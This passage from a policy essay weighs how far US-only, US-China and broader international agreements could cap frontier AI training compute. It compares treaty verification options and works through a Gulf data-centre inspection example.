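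Spending is also concentrated. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Frontier training is even more concentrated. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute as of August 2026. The chart groups compute by the countries associated with each model, so it doesn't show where the training took place.

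If computing capacity is still distributed among countries as it was in 2025, and the world has 37 million H100e, about 3.7 million are outside both countries. They belong to many different owners, but a developer that gathered a twentieth of them, or 185,000, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 16 days at the working speed assumed earlier.

### Starting with the United States alone

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from frontier AI employees, calls on the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It does not call for any country to slow down immediately.

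In an August reply, the AI Futures Project argued for starting with domestic limits. The US government can impose these without another government's consent, though some would need an act of Congress. It could also choose auditors faster than it could agree on them with China.

The project estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months in raw capability. If American developers stopped completely, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because much of Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. China would close the gap in 4 to 8 months at its present pace, so taking a year implies that Chinese developers would advance at a third to two-thirds of their present speed once they had nothing new to copy. In 2025, Scher and colleagues gave a shorter estimate of around six months.

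*America First*, an essay from the same summer, takes the idea further. If Chinese labs depend on public American models, slowing progress in those models might slow the whole world without a treaty. American labs could even keep their lead by releasing models more slowly while continuing to improve them internally. The evidence is thin, mostly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of how much Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, owes to American models. The essay calls its argument speculation and notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use. It also makes the useful suggestion of measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American ones.

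Many people object that a rival would simply gain from American restraint. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states the underlying condition: restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The AI Futures Project offers several replies:

- China may follow, because it also wants AI development to be safe.
- If it doesn't, the experience would still help to set up an international regime later.
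- The United States could speed up again before China overtook it.
- American companies can't yet keep a determined state's spies out. If they race to superhuman AI, China might have the same models soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

The third reply depends on good intelligence. With a lead of only four months, officials would have to notice a Chinese advance, agree on what it meant and let American training restart within a few weeks to keep much of that lead. A secret Chinese model would make that harder. The fourth reply is stronger, but it depends on the security work being done, because slowing down wouldn't protect any files by itself.

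The project accepts that one country acting alone can gain at most about a year. It would tighten the American limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. In an illustrative example with assumptions favourable to the policy, regulation that keeps the United States ahead cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% at full speed to 40%, so most of the danger would remain.

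American developers might also move abroad. As Lawfare points out, US regulators lack jurisdiction over data centres in other countries. Congress could still pass a law that covered American companies' operations overseas, and officials could attach conditions to chip exports. A company that moved its headquarters and bought its chips elsewhere would be harder to regulate in either way.

### Adding China

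An agreement between the two countries would cover nearly all current frontier developers and about 90% of known GPU clusters by location. Either government could still cheat in secret, and developers in other countries could continue openly. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up "likely in a couple of years".

The US and China have begun to talk about AI. The subject came up during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they would not provide information about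 training that proceeds without incident.

A July 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment argues that countries should work in parallel, each regulating its own developers and sharing tests and safeguards. China would have experience to offer, since it has required companies to register and test models for several years without dramatically slowing innovation. This approach would be easy to start, but each government would be checking its own compliance, which is a poor way to enforce a limit that either side badly wants to break.

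The most direct evidence of what experts in both countries might accept is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper first turns broad goals into specific, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Examples of these might be, respectively, an auditor inside a lab, a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced a certain answer, and monitoring equipment in a data centre.

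The paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and says that finding practical arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. It also looks at how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. That is a realistic first project, because each side would suspect a device that the other had built alone. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments ratified limits on such tests.

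Some of the tools already exist as prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of its computations. Amodo sells hardware engineering in this field, so its confidence that verification is possible should carry somewhat less weight. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack monitoring equipment on H100 servers and publish the results, including the failures. This kind of test is better evidence than a demonstration by the company that built the equipment.

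The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each government might have to temporarily shut down most of its GPUs to enforce a slowdown. An American regulator could instead audit a few companies and threaten them with penalties.

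### Bringing in hosts, suppliers and holdouts

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would make the same two countries the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could later admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but the agreement itself would be open to as many countries as possible.

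They expect nearly every state to join once the United States and China have joined. Members would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states might face economic sanctions.

The draft would first restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that don't join. If a country still tries to build superintelligence, members would use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. They could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft allows such strong measures because Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

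This approach would probably work on small countries that import all their chips. It is much less likely to work on a large nuclear-armed state such as India or Russia, which could endure sanctions for years and retaliate against an attack. Governments that don't share MIRI's view of the danger would also hesitate to threaten force over a data centre.

The suppliers, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, have a different complaint. Export controls depend on them, and they would bear much of the commercial cost without a seat on the council at the start. Taiwan is a special problem because Beijing claims the island and most governments don't recognise it as a state. It seems unlikely to welcome inspectors from a body that China helps to run. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under arrangements that involve the United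 States, although Taiwan isn't a member. A similar arrangement for TSMC, perhaps with inspectors from neutral countries, could partly solve the problem.

Scher and colleagues don't estimate how long countries outside a coalition of this size would take to catch up. They estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Outsiders that kept their chips but couldn't buy new ones would need less time than that, but more than the couple of years they would need under a US-China agreement.

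### What near-universal membership would add

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The elements he listed included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

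Guterres's framework would mostly involve examining finished models, and he didn't propose inspecting data centres or limiting training. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. But the framework could bring in governments that have never had a say. Of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

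These countries have their own reasons to join. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments that buy AI services to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power. A verification regime could offer both in return for membership. A shared pool would also be easier to monitor than many small clusters.

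French President Emmanuel Macron suggested another incentive, arguing at the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. The requirement would put pressure on developers in countries outside the regime if they wanted to sell in Europe, but not if they kept their models for internal use.

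Most countries have no large AI cluster, so their duties could be light. The International Atomic Energy Agency already suspends most routine inspections for states with little or no nuclear material. An AI regime could require these countries only to report chip imports and to admit inspectors if a suspicious site appeared.

The table applies the 2025 location shares to a world total of 37 million H100e. No source gives the new members' share of the compute outside the United States and China, so the third row assumes that they host four-fifths of it.

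| Members | Known compute covered | H100e outside | Who could defect | Time outsiders might need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 75% | 9.3 million | China, and American developers that move abroad | Six months to about a year |
| United States and China | 90% | 3.7 million | Either government in secret, and developers elsewhere | A couple of years |
| Those two with the main hosts and suppliers | 98% | 740,000 | A host that expels inspectors, or holdouts with existing chips | Longer, with no published estimate |
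| Nearly all countries | Almost all declared chips | 555,000 hidden, if the regime misses *Plan A*'s 1.5% | Secret projects and members that withdraw | More than a decade to an intelligence explosion, by *Plan A*'s estimate |

On these assumptions, the main hosts and suppliers would bring about 3 million H100e into the regime, and all other countries together would add less than a million. Near-universal membership matters more for keeping developers from moving training to non-member countries than for the chips it would cover today. A regime could reasonably begin without it, as long as the suppliers agreed not to equip countries that stayed out.

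### One data centre in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a host country that frontier developers need. President Trump's 2025 visit to the region led to an agreement to build what The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States, despite fears that China might get access to chips and data through the Gulf. CNAS (2025) recommended going ahead with such partnerships, with security measures and safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

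Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre there and rents 58,000 H100e to a French developer for 100 days, enough for the 2 × 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier Texas example. All three countries belong to the regime.

The UAE should declare the site because the building is on its territory and its government can compel the operator to answer questions. The UAE would also have to admit the inspectors, whatever the American owner had promised, because Emirati officials issue the visas and Emirati police could stop a visitor at the gate.

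France should declare the training run, since French law covers the people who planned it. The European Commission could demand the developer's documents if the model was going to be placed on the EU market, but it couldn't enter a building in Abu Dhabi. The United States should report the chips its exporters sent and require the cloud company to hand over its usage records.

Inspectors could then compare the declarations. If American records showed 58,000 H100e and the UAE declared 50,000, the inspectors would ask about the missing 8,000, which would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a year. If the treaty capped each country's total compute, it would also have to specify which country's total the chips counted towards. Assigning chips to the host country and training runs to the developer's home country would avoid double counting.

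The INF Treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union, but many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, which let Soviet inspectors onto the bases. An AI treaty between the United States and China could use the same arrangement for countries that host covered facilities but don't want to join the whole regime.

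If France stayed out, the UAE and the cloud company could still observe the job and cut it off, but nobody could compel the developer's staff to explain it. If the United States stayed out, the UAE might be able to obtain the records itself, because, as Brookings warns, host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. Those powers worry American officials, but a verifier could benefit from them.

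War could also interrupt the checks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Iranian state media said the Bahrain facility was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. After such an attack, inspectors might have to stay away for weeks while workers moved surviving chips elsewhere. The regime would need to count every missing chip as working until someone proved otherwise, as MIRI's draft does for broken chips.

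The hardest case is if the UAE stays outside the regime. The cloud company could invite inspectors, but the government could turn them away. The United States could then threaten to withhold the next shipment of chips, but that threat would weaken over time. Brookings expects host countries to gain leverage as American companies come to depend on sites that are expensive to replace. The United States would therefore do better to make inspection rights a condition of the first export licence.
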